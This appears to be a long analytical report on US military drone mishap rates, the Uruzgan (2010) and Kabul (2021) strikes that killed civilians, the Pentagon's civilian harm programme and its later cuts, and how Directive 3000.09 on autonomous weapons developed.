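The Army's drone accident record got worse after its wars wound down. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021), an article by a warrant officer at the Army's safety centre, reports that the Shadow drone's flight hours fell from 77,286 in fiscal 2017 to about 30,700 in fiscal 2021, while its rate of Class B and C mishaps nearly doubled. Human error accounted for 40 percent of Shadow mishaps in fiscal 2019 to 2021, up from 17 percent in the previous three years. For the larger Gray Eagle, the share averaged 41 percent over five years. Equipment failure still caused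 most Army drone mishaps.

Koch attributes the human errors mainly to weak supervision and low standards. One crew had not loaded the terrain data and flew its aircraft into the ground. Another launched in the wrong flight mode, and the aircraft pitched down straight after takeoff. Lack of practice also fits the figures and is at least as plausible an explanation, since GAO had already found that most Shadow units were flying less than half the required minimum.

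The Air Force's public table of Reaper mishaps stops at fiscal 2021. From 2015 to 2021, the Reaper averaged 7.2 Class A mishaps and nearly 4.6 destroyed aircraft a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025). Across all its drones, the service had 87 Class A mishaps from 2018 to August 2025, according to *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025). Only three of them occurred in the first ten months of fiscal 2025.

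By late May 2026, the Air Force had recorded 11 accidents for the year, its lowest rate of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* (2026). These preliminary figures cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft together.

Enemy fire has become a bigger danger to the Reaper than accidents. Task & Purpose reports that of at least 35 Reapers lost in recent years, 12 went down in accidents and the rest were shot down.

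### Was it an acceptable price?

The argument for tolerating drone crashes is that they kill no crew. The Pentagon had called drones "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose, since 2001, and in the early 2000s a Predator without its sensors cost $2.4 million. Commanders who wanted video of a road that night could reasonably prefer an imperfect aircraft to none. Some still make a version of this argument. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief* reported that the service's chief called the Reaper the "most valuable player" of the 2026 war with Iran despite its losses.

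This argument was stronger for the Predator than it is for later aircraft, because they cost more. The Reaper that crashed in the Mediterranean in December 2024 was worth $13 million, and a standard model of its successor, the MQ-9B, costs around $30 million. A retired general told Task & Purpose that there was no plan to replace the Reapers being shot down. The argument also ignores the danger to people on the ground, who escaped harm in the Arizona crash by luck.

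The opposing view is that the services felt less pressure to learn from crashes because no crews died. Guzzetti and Schulze asked why a console could keep freezing when nobody would tolerate that in a crewed aircraft's cockpit. Williams gave low cost as one reason the investigations were thin. The pressure is easy to see when people die. The Associated Press' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025) reports that members of Congress demanded answers after the rate of severe military aircraft accidents rose 55 percent in four years and several fatal crashes followed in 2025.

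The Predator's accident rate fell about as fast as the F-16's, which is evidence against the strong form of this view, that the Air Force needed pilots to die before it would learn. The cost and embarrassment of drone crashes evidently gave it some reason to improve. Drones accounted for a fifth of all Air Force Class A mishaps in fiscal 2004 to 2006, when the defence secretary had told the services to cut mishaps by at least half.

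That pressure was much weaker for drones too cheap to appear in the Class A figures. Up to fiscal 2003, the Pioneer had 334 mishaps per 100,000 hours and the Hunter 55, according to a military review that Nullmeyer and colleagues cite. Their awkward landings explain part of this, but the military had used the Pioneer since 1985 and was still losing aircraft in the same way.

Known faults could persist even on expensive drones. Defense News' *Lost propeller caused $13M military Reaper drone to crash into sea* (2025) reports that the propeller in the Mediterranean crash became disconnected from the engine. The manufacturer thought the most likely cause was a retaining ring, a part with a "history of excessive wear and failure". The Air Force replaced these rings after 3,000 flight hours, and this one had flown about half that. The investigator could not confirm the cause because the wreck was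 at the bottom of the sea.

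## Rules of engagement and strike decisions, from Uruzgan in 2010 to Kabul in 2021

The worst errors in using drones killed people on the ground, and they could happen even when the aircraft was working properly. On 21 February 2010, in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles for more than three hours and treated them as a Taliban force. Army helicopters then destroyed the vehicles and killed up to 23 civilians.

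Rules meant to prevent such deaths already existed, and the American commander in Afghanistan had tightened them less than eight months earlier. In this respect, strike rules were ahead of drone manuals and training. But the rules offered little help to people who had to interpret hours of video and disagreed about what it showed.

### What the rules required

Three definitions in the rules of engagement for Afghanistan mattered most. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, a study for the campaign group Article 36, sets them out:

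- **Positive identification** meant "reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target".
- **Hostile intent** meant a threat of imminent force against American forces or other people and property they were protecting.
- **Imminent**, under wording adopted in 2005, did "not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

Together they allowed troops to attack people who had not yet attacked them, which lawyers call anticipatory self-defence. An older standard, from a dispute over a steamer the British sank in 1837, required a threat so pressing that it left no time to deliberate, but the American wording set no time limit.

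The target determined who could approve a strike. If a ground commander judged that a group posed an imminent threat, he could order the attack himself, and the air controller beside him cleared the aircraft to fire. A strike to kill a listed "high-value individual" who posed no such threat needed further clearance through the air operations centre in Qatar. Special Forces teams under fire from a house had sometimes asked their task force commander for permission to bomb it, and he had sometimes refused.

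Commanders added tactical directives to the rules of engagement, telling troops how to use the force that the rules allowed. The first three each followed a disaster, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, part of the geographer Derek Gregory's long reconstruction of the Uruzgan strike. In June 2007, after airstrikes in Herat province reportedly killed 40 to 60 civilians, General Dan McNeill required estimates of likely civilian casualties before planned strikes. After as many as 92 civilians died at Azizabad in August 2008, General David McKiernan set up a unit to track civilian casualties and ordered prompt investigations.

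General Stanley McChrystal issued the third directive on 2 July 2009, two months after strikes near the village of Granai killed between 26 and 147 civilians. He told commanders at all levels to limit air attacks on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be hurt. They could still call in aircraft to defend themselves when they had no other option.

Over the next 12 months, civilian casualties attributed to American and allied forces fell by 28 percent, and deaths from airstrikes fell by more than a third. A senior air commander thought the new wording mattered less than McChrystal's habit of questioning his subordinates every day. The figures do not show how much each contributed, but they suggest that a determined commander could reduce civilian deaths without any change in the law.

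Nothing in the published extracts suggests that anyone wrote these rules with constant drone video in mind. The definitions applied to every weapon. The directives were a response to airstrikes in support of ground troops, mostly by gunships, fighters and a bomber, although a Reaper took part at Azizabad. Neither the extracts nor the outdated Predator manuals covered how clearly a crew must see a rifle before reporting it, or who should settle a disagreement between two groups watching the same video.

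### Three hours over Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February, helicopters landed a 12-man Special Forces team and about 50 Afghan soldiers and police near the village of Khod to look for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack them. A few miles to the north, the crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles heading towards the village.

The team's air controller had made up his mind by 4:55 a.m. He radioed that the vehicles were "bad" and added, "we're gonna have to work on trying to get enough to engage". Holder points out that the only link between the vehicles and the intercepted calls was that they were in the same area.

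The gunship crew could not tell whether the passengers had weapons. The controller first considered holding the vehicles back by firing between them and his team, then asked the Predator crew to look for weapons so that the team could attack the vehicles. The Predator started tracking the vehicles at about 5:10. Two minutes later its pilot reported "definite tactical movement", although he could not identify any weapons.

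Video analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida, known as screeners, were watching the same video. They typed their observations into a chat room, where a member of the Predator crew read them out. They had no direct link to the controller in Afghanistan, so what he learned from them depended on what the pilot chose to radio. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs the main exchanges from the Army's investigation file:

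| Time | What the analysts reported | What the Predator pilot told the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 5:36–5:38 | At least one child near a vehicle, then two | "Two possible children", along with a possible rifle |
| 5:40–5:41 | A man helped a child into a vehicle | "Potential use of human shields", after the crew saw what looked like a scuffle |
| From 7:10 | The vehicles were leaving the area and were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking" | He did not pass this on |
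| 7:38–7:40 | 21 men, no women and two possible children, later revised to one adolescent | The same count, then "early teens", then one adolescent |

The crew's conversation explains some of the differences. When the first report of a child arrived, the camera operator swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. Earlier, he had said that no weapons were visible because the men hid them under their clothes. The camera operator took the passengers' stop for dawn prayers as a sign that they were Taliban.

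The analysts made mistakes too. They agreed with the crew that some passengers were carrying weapons, when nobody was, and they did not see any of the women, who were travelling with several children. But they noticed the children early and correctly judged that the vehicles were driving away.

The controller received a softened version of the reports about children and discounted it further. When the pilot described the children as adolescents, the controller replied that "12-13 years old with a weapon is just as dangerous".

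The request for helicopters also changed as it passed along the chain. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, using an informal Special Forces procedure. By the time the request reached the helicopter base, it described troops already in a fight. Two Kiowa helicopters took off at 6:30, and one crew radioed that it was responding to 35 to 50 Taliban and vehicles with heavy weapons, although nobody had identified heavy weapons in the vehicles.

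After the prayer stop the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The controller wondered whether they were trying to outflank his team or avoid it, and the Predator crew kept looking for roads that would lead the vehicles back. The ground commander had other reasons to fear being surrounded. There were more intercepted calls about fighters gathering, women and children were leaving nearby villages, and he could hear a checkpoint to the south exchanging fire with insurgents.

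His headquarters should have helped him make sense of all this. At the Special Forces command post in Kandahar, the officer on night duty had been in the job for three weeks and had little training. The three more senior officers were asleep. The night officer made no entries in the log for two hours after 5:36.

The day officer took over at 7:35 and soon fetched the unit's lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan. Cowan read the chat messages, watched the Predator's video and asked how far the vehicles were from the team. They were 12.8 kilometres away, more than twice as far as when the gunship first saw them. Cowan told the task force's commander that he saw no hostile act or hostile intent and insufficient grounds for an airstrike. He reasoned that the video was so poor that anyone recognisable as a child must be quite young.

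A colonel at the next headquarters up, in Bagram, was pressing for a strike because he thought the vehicles were approaching Khod. He later admitted he had not consulted a map. The officers in Kandahar instead agreed to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, but the ground commander did not know about this plan. He later said he had reported, between 8:20 and 8:30, his own plan to attack. Investigators could not check this because the surviving record of his reports ended at 6:50.

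At about 8:45 the Kiowas fired missiles and rockets. The crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were present. The passengers were mostly Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. They included students, shopkeepers and people going to medical appointments.

Within six minutes someone watching the wreckage reported seeing women, and within 25 minutes someone reported children. But the two command posts responsible for the operation took about 12 hours to report likely civilian casualties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*. Stars and Stripes reported that the special operations headquarters at first refused to pass the information on, and that the report finally came from a surgeon treating survivors.

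The number of dead remains uncertain. Village elders named 23 people, and the Army made 23 payments to bereaved families. Holder says that the military's investigation identified 15 or 16 dead, while the Afghan cabinet put the number at 27.

### McHale's findings

McChrystal ordered an investigation within hours of learning about the deaths. Major General Timothy McHale led it with five senior officers and a group of legal advisers. They interviewed witnesses in Afghanistan and, by telephone, in the United States, and built a 66-foot timeline around the walls of a hangar. The released file is more than 2,000 pages long, with many passages blacked out.

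According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's summary of the findings, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the Predator crew reported inaccurately and ignored or played down signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force. The summary also says the command posts failed to analyse the information they had and pass it to the ground commander. He had waited patiently for several hours, but he did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going.

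McHale also concluded that the crew had wanted to use force, and that this had distorted its reports. One of his investigators counted 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed to lean towards confirming the target. The crew's squadron commander replied that crew members made such remarks only over the intercom, and that the remarks did not affect what the pilot radioed. He also said the air controller had been leaning towards a strike before the Predator arrived.

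The squadron commander was right about the controller, whose "bad" remark came about 15 minutes before the Predator began tracking. His defence of the pilot is weaker, because the analysts' most important assessment never reached the troops on the ground.

McChrystal reprimanded four senior officers and admonished two junior ones. McHale could criticise the Air Force crew but could not recommend punishing them, because his was an Army inquiry. The Air Force investigated separately at McChrystal's request and concluded that the pilot had acted responsibly by reporting the vehicles' position and leaving the ground commander to interpret it. But the commander never heard the crew's interpretation, so he could not take it into account. The US Air Force (2010) acknowledged that "mistakes were made" and pointed out that its drones had not fired.

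The changes dealt mainly with training:

- Troops preparing to deploy would study realistic cases and learn standard terms for describing what they saw.
- A travelling team would test and train command posts in Afghanistan, including on how to identify combatants under the rules of engagement.
- The units involved would retrain on reporting civilian casualties.
- McChrystal asked the Air Force for command-level guidance on drone tactics.

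Some words mattered because they carried a judgement. "Flanking" implied an attack, and "military-aged male", which the crew used repeatedly, suggested a fighter. McHale recommended banning the term "military-aged male", and McChrystal agreed.

### What the drone contributed

At Uruzgan, Army helicopters fired the missiles on an Army commander's orders, so the strike is not in itself a case against remote warfare in general. A similar disaster had already happened with crewed aircraft. At Kunduz in September 2009, a German commander declared that his troops were in contact with the enemy, although his nearest troops were about 10 kilometres away. Two American F-15 crews saw crowds around a pair of hijacked fuel tankers and suggested a low pass to scatter them. The commander overruled the crews, and the bombing killed an estimated 60 to more than 140 civilians.

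Still, the drone probably made the Uruzgan strike possible. The gunship left at 5:34 because it was short of fuel, and without the Predator the team might well have lost sight of the vehicles. The Predator also supplied the reports of weapons that the team needed before it could attack.

The same video could have prevented the strike. Analysts in Florida saw children in it, and a lawyer in Kandahar rejected the case for attacking based on it. More cameras or a sharper picture might have helped, but the main failure was in getting these correct conclusions to the man making the decision.

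The available record also makes Uruzgan look more like a Predator failure than it was. The Predator recorded its crew's conversations, so the public can read what the pilot and camera operator said to each other, but it has no comparable record of what the ground commander and his controller said between radio calls. Gregory warns that many critics have relied on the transcript alone and so have put too much blame on the crew.

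One case also cannot show how often this happened. In 2010, drones released 278 of the 5,102 bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used in Afghanistan, about 5 percent, though they often found targets for other aircraft. A 2013 study that Gregory cites found that drone strikes there were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by conventional aircraft. That difference alone does not show whether drones were less accurate or attacked different kinds of targets.

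### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone crew watched a car in Kabul for eight hours before a missile hit it, killing three men and seven children. American forces were evacuating people from the city's airport, where a bombing three days earlier had killed 13 service members and at least 170 Afghans, and they had received intelligence warnings of more attacks.

The military's first public statements about the strike were wrong. Lieutenant General Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reconstructed the events without relying on the earlier reviews. He interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved. His full report is classified, but the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan*, a short public summary, gives the conclusions. ("CIVCAS" is military shorthand for civilian casualties.)

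Said found that the people involved sincerely believed the car was an imminent threat, and that they had broken no law. He attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, breakdowns in communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to fit new information to what one already believes. The summary does not identify the errors, so outsiders cannot judge how serious they were or whether the legal finding was sound.

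As in Uruzgan, the people watching in Kabul started with a real threat in the area, linked it to the wrong vehicle and interpreted the vehicle's movements accordingly. Long observation did not correct the mistake in either case, and may have strengthened it by supplying more ambiguous movements to interpret. The main difference was that the people protecting the Kabul airport were under more pressure. The team at Khod had some reason to fear an attack, but those at the airport had just seen one kill more than 180 people.

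After the Kabul strike, Lt. Gen. Sami Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a strike, and a review of how crews check for civilians. The Army had identified much the same weaknesses in communication and interpretation after Uruzgan. This makes it doubtful that the military as a whole had learned the earlier lessons, although two notorious failures can't show how often someone stopped a strike in time.

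### Would better compliance with the law have helped?

Both inquiries cleared the people involved of breaking the law. McHale found that the Uruzgan strike was within the rules of engagement, although it went against the intent of McChrystal's directive. Holder sees this as evidence against a common position in arms-control talks, that governments need only follow the existing laws of war more closely, without new limits on particular weapons.

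Holder thinks the effort to comply helped cause the deaths, a stronger claim than that lawful strikes can kill civilians. To justify an attack, the controller and the Predator crew needed to see weapons, adult men and threatening movement, so they looked for those things and explained away whatever did not fit. Holder argues that their task had become meeting the conditions for a strike, and that in the recorded conversations they never seriously asked whether the passengers were fighters. He does not accuse them of knowingly targeting civilians.

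Because "imminent" was loosely defined, the crew could go on treating the vehicles as a threat as long as they might turn back. Witnesses' estimates of how long the vehicles would have needed to reach Khod ranged from 15 or 20 minutes, by the ground commander, to about three hours, by one of the helicopter pilots.

But the rules did not require the controller and ground commander to conclude what they did. McHale criticised the team for using "positive identification" to mean spotting a weapon, when it meant reasonable certainty that the target was legitimate. Cowan looked at the same video and advised against a strike under the same rules. If his advice had reached the ground commander, careful attention to the rules might have saved the passengers. A military's finding that its own strike was lawful also does not prove that the people involved applied the law well.

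Cowan's testimony is inconclusive because he also told investigators that the vehicles met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times". If even the lawyer who opposed the strike said this, the definition did little to restrain anyone. Holder also acknowledges that he cannot show from one incident that other crews behaved the same way.

Holder is right that finding a strike legal does not show it was acceptable. His stronger claim, that better compliance would not have prevented the deaths, is less well supported. At Uruzgan, better understanding the existing rules or obeying McChrystal's stricter directive could have helped. Kabul gives his claim some support, but the public summary has too little detail to test it.

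### The civilian harm plan and what remained of it

The Department of Defense eventually tried to make civilian protection depend less on individual commanders. Congress had required a department-wide policy on civilian casualties in the defence act for fiscal 2019. In August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike, the department issued a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of fiscal 2025. The binding policy, Instruction 3000.17, followed on 21 December 2023, almost 14 years after Uruzgan.

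The plan addressed several of the failures at Uruzgan and Kabul. The Pentagon put specialists in its regional commands to study where civilians lived and worked, and in some cases to challenge proposed strikes. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence trained staff and collected lessons. The Pentagon's inspector general found that by February 2025 the department had mostly carried out seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly carried out the other four (DoD OIG, 2026).

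Progress had already been slow. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the committee in charge did not say which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. Then, in February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed major changes. By April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals. But the department had stopped funding a planned database, the committee had stopped meeting, and many of the specialists had left or moved to other jobs. None of the 11 objectives was complete at the deadline.

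Hegseth had asked senior commanders early in 2025 to choose among cutting the staff by 65 percent, keeping only a small central office, and closing the programme. Nine commands chose the 65 percent cut and two asked to keep everything, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). US Central Command argued that cuts would increase the risk of attacking the wrong target. It wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists and said it needed at least nine, but it had one when the war with Iran began in 2026.

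The department's civilian protection staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported from an unpublished Pentagon document that the Center of Excellence went from 40 people to nine during 2025. The Center was also developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The whole effort had cost an estimated $80 million a year, a tiny part of the defence budget, so saving money was probably not the main reason for the cuts. Hegseth had complained publicly about "overbearing rules of engagement".

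Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reported that the administration had also lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force and widened the categories of permitted targets.

The Pentagon's inspector general warned in May 2026 that the department might no longer be complying with Instruction 3000.17, the civilian harm policy that federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief said reviews were under way but rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance. A year earlier, the department had asked Congress to repeal the law behind its civilian harm reduction programme, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leaders that removing the programme's money had already broken the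 law.

American operations killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, by the Pentagon's count. Two strikes in Yemen caused most of the deaths. The count excludes everyone killed in attacks on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). On the first day of the Iran war in February 2026, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 100 children.

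Early accounts of the Minab investigation blamed outdated intelligence. The specialists' work included checking whether a supposed military building was a school, so the cuts may have contributed to the error, though nobody has yet shown that they did. The investigation was still open at the end of August 2026, and even a full staff could have missed the error in the opening hours of a large air campaign.

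In April 2026 the policy chief proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported the proposal. Hegseth had still not approved it on 31 August, according to *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026). The following month, Western governments met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that the United States had co-founded the group but sent no delegation.

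## Legal review of weapons and the 2012 directive on autonomy

The lawyer in Kandahar who advised against the Uruzgan strike was judging a single attack. Military lawyers also review weapons before troops receive them. That review had little effect on drones because it covers the weapon itself, and the disputes were about how people used it. In November 2012 the Pentagon added another check, Directive 3000.09, for weapons that choose their own targets. As far as the public record shows, it issued the directive before it had a weapon that needed the check.

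### What a weapons review asks

A lawyer reviewing a new weapon has three questions to answer:

- Does international law ban it outright, as it bans chemical weapons?
- Would it by its nature cause suffering that serves no military purpose? Weapons that wound with fragments X-rays cannot detect fail this test.
- Can troops aim it at a lawful target, or would it hit soldiers and civilians without distinction?

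According to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), the United States has conducted legal reviews of weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, and Directive 5000.01, its general policy on buying weapons, now requires them. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* explains that a second policy, Directive 2311.01, covers modified weapons as well as new ones.

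A treaty requires many other countries to do much the same. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges member states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol. Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, points out that the duty falls on states, not on the companies that make the weapons.

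The armed Predator shows how little such a review could settle. No rule bans an aircraft because its pilot sits on the ground, and a Pentagon committee had already decided that the Predator was not a banned cruise missile. The Hellfire had an ordinary explosive charge, helicopters already carried it, and a laser let the crew aim it at one vehicle. Mounting a lawful missile on a lawful aircraft does not normally make either unlawful. Lawyers do review modifications like the fragmenting warhead that the Predator team wanted in 2001, but armies routinely use fragmentation weapons.

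The disputes that followed were about decisions made during operations. In October 2001, commanders disagreed over who could order a shot. At Uruzgan and in Kabul, the people watching vehicles misjudged who was in them. Crewed helicopters fired the missiles at Uruzgan, so a ban on armed Predators would have left those weapons in service. A legal reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions, such as use only away from towns, but cannot decide years ahead whether a particular car is a threat. The Pentagon left such questions to rules of engagement, commanders' directives and, from 2023, its civilian harm policy.

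This division of labour works less well when a machine chooses the target. Whether a bus is mistaken for a tank then depends partly on how the weapon works. A lawyer reviewing the weapon has to know how reliably it tells the two apart, in what surroundings, and against an enemy who is trying to fool it, which requires test data.

### What the directive required in 2012

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. It was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). Two days before the signing, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic had published a report calling for a ban on such weapons. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a Pentagon working group had drafted the directive. That summer, the Defense Science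 Board, which advises the Pentagon, had urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as the Federation of American Scientists noted.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- A **semi-autonomous** weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. It may find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to impact. A "fire and forget" missile normally belongs here.
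- An **autonomous** weapon selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it.
- A **human-supervised** autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but a person can step in and stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

A sophisticated missile can therefore be semi-autonomous, while a crude one that attacks anything emitting a radar signal can be autonomous.

The directive's stated aim was to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The term means the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not intend to attack, and includes excessive harm to bystanders. The directive lists a broad range of possible failures, including coding errors, jamming, human error and unforeseen situations on the battlefield.

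This aim fits some of the earlier problems with robots better than others. If a SWORDS robot had fired without a command, that would have been an unintended engagement. The aim fits the Uruzgan strike poorly, because the ground commander and the helicopter crews meant to destroy the vehicles, and weapons that worked perfectly would have killed the same people.

The directive required three senior officials to approve the most sensitive weapons twice: the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

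1. **Before formal development**, they had to make sure that the design would let commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The weapon also had to finish an attack within the time the commander intended, or else break off or ask for further instructions. The officials needed to see safety features, a plan for testing and a preliminary legal review.
2. **Before fielding**, they had to make sure that testers had assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures. Operators had to be able to understand the controls. Training, tactics and doctrine had to be available and in use, and lawyers had to have completed a full review.

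The second stage covers much of what the armed Predator lacked in October 2001, including finished tactics and an independent test.

Some requirements applied even to weapons that did not need senior approval. After any software change, testers had to check that it had not weakened critical safety features. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle was not allowed to start choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. Engineers had already built a similar precaution against lost links into SWORDS.

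### What it left out

The directive exempted three groups of weapons from senior review. The first was semi-autonomous weapons. The second was human-supervised weapons that protected crewed bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets. The third was autonomous systems that used non-lethal, non-physical force, such as some kinds of radar jamming, against equipment.

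Other things lay outside the directive altogether, including cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, and munitions that an operator guides by laser or wire.

These rules would have had little effect on the machines used in Iraq and Afghanistan. The bomb-disposal robots were unarmed, and the Hellfire missile was laser-guided. An armed Predator or SWORDS robot was at most semi-autonomous, because a person selected every target. The directive would not have required the three officials to review any of them, although its general testing and training requirements could have applied to the armed ones.

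The directive also allowed the three officials, in cases of urgent military need, to ask the deputy defence secretary to waive all the senior review's requirements except the legal review. Most of the ground robots had reached the wars on the grounds of urgent need. If the Pentagon had fielded an autonomous weapon the same way, the legal review might have been the only one of those requirements it still had to meet.

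### The belief that a human must be in the loop

Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require that a human always be "in the loop", meaning that a person selects each target or group of targets, although people often say it does.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. It quotes a 2018 government paper saying that what counts as "appropriate" human judgment can vary with the weapon, the setting and the type of warfare. The service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person can satisfy the requirement for such judgment by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

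The directive allowed supervised guns that defend ships, and even exempted them from senior review. Such a gun chooses which incoming missile to shoot at while a person watches, ready to stop it.

The 2012 directive set out how officials could approve a lethal autonomous weapon without waiving anything, but misreadings began early. Stop Killer Robots' *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) credited the directive with a basic requirement for a human in the loop when deciding to use lethal force. It also described the policy as allowing only non-lethal fully autonomous weapons for up to ten years, unless senior officials waived it. The ten years presumably came from a clause under which the directive would expire in November 2022 if nobody renewed it. Gubrud (2012) was closer to the text in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Six days after the directive's release, he read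 it as presuming that the United States would develop and use lethal autonomous weapons.

The mistake is understandable, because lethal weapons that chose their own targets needed approval from the department's top officials unless they fell under the defensive exemption. A Defense Department official was still making it in June 2026, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". If officials believe this, they may expect more from the policy than it provides.

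### What the 2023 reissue changed

The Pentagon amended the directive in May 2017 and replaced it on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who directed the office responsible for the new version, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) that one aim was to make the language clear to people inside and outside the department.

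The main changes made some requirements stricter and others looser:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Changes to an approved weapon | Further testing | Further testing, and a new senior review if changes to algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take the weapon outside its approval |
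| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed bases and platforms | Also those that defend a crewed base from another location, and those that defend uncrewed vehicles |
| Meaning of "fielding" | Not defined | Any operational use, including by prototypes |
| How to start a review | Apply to three officials | Apply to the policy under secretary, with advice from a new working group |
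| Urgent waiver | All three officials request it; the legal review stays | Any one official may request it; the clause no longer mentions the legal review |

Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, went through the new text clause by clause. Paul Scharre had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, so he is not an independent judge of its basic design, but he also points out where the wording became weaker. The old text called for measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the new one called for measures to "provide sufficient confidence" that they would. The new text also defined minimising failures as reducing them to an acceptable level. This standard is softer but more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle.

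Scharre thought the rule on modified weapons was particularly important. It meant that approval covered a weapon as its reviewers had understood it and did not automatically extend to later changes to its software. The reissue also required monitoring after fielding and technology that the relevant staff could understand and audit, and it tied the directive to the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI.

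The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts prototypes, including technology demonstrations, as fielded once troops use them in operations. This definition closed the kind of gap that had let the Predator go to Bosnia as a technology demonstration, so an autonomous weapon could no longer avoid review by remaining officially experimental.

The change to the waiver is harder to interpret. The 2012 directive allowed every requirement except the legal review to be waived for an urgent need. The 2023 clause allows the deputy secretary to waive the whole section on senior review, including the duty of senior officials to confirm that the legal review is complete. A separate paragraph and the department's general policies still require a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. Most likely, lawyers must still review the weapon under a waiver, but senior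 officials need not confirm that they have.

Scharre considered the definition of a "specific target group" the most important clarification. A person who selects such a group has selected the target, so a weapon that attacks the group's members remains semi-autonomous. The 2023 text gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example and excludes general classes, such as all tanks of one model.

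Even this definition leaves difficult cases. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one under the original order. If they may, the swarm needs no senior review, even though software would be deciding which tanks belonged to the group during much of the attack.

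Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the reissued directive revised the policy without radically changing it, and called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. That criticism is fair if the goal is to prohibit some of these weapons, which neither version set out to do.

### Was the rule ahead of the weapon?

In 2013 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but some older weapons arguably met the Pentagon's definition. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, according to Just Security, and American ships had carried automatic defensive guns for decades. The directive came long after those guns and exempted them. For weapons that search for targets, it seems to have come before any American deployment, which makes it early by the measure of lag used for the Predator's manuals and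 tests.

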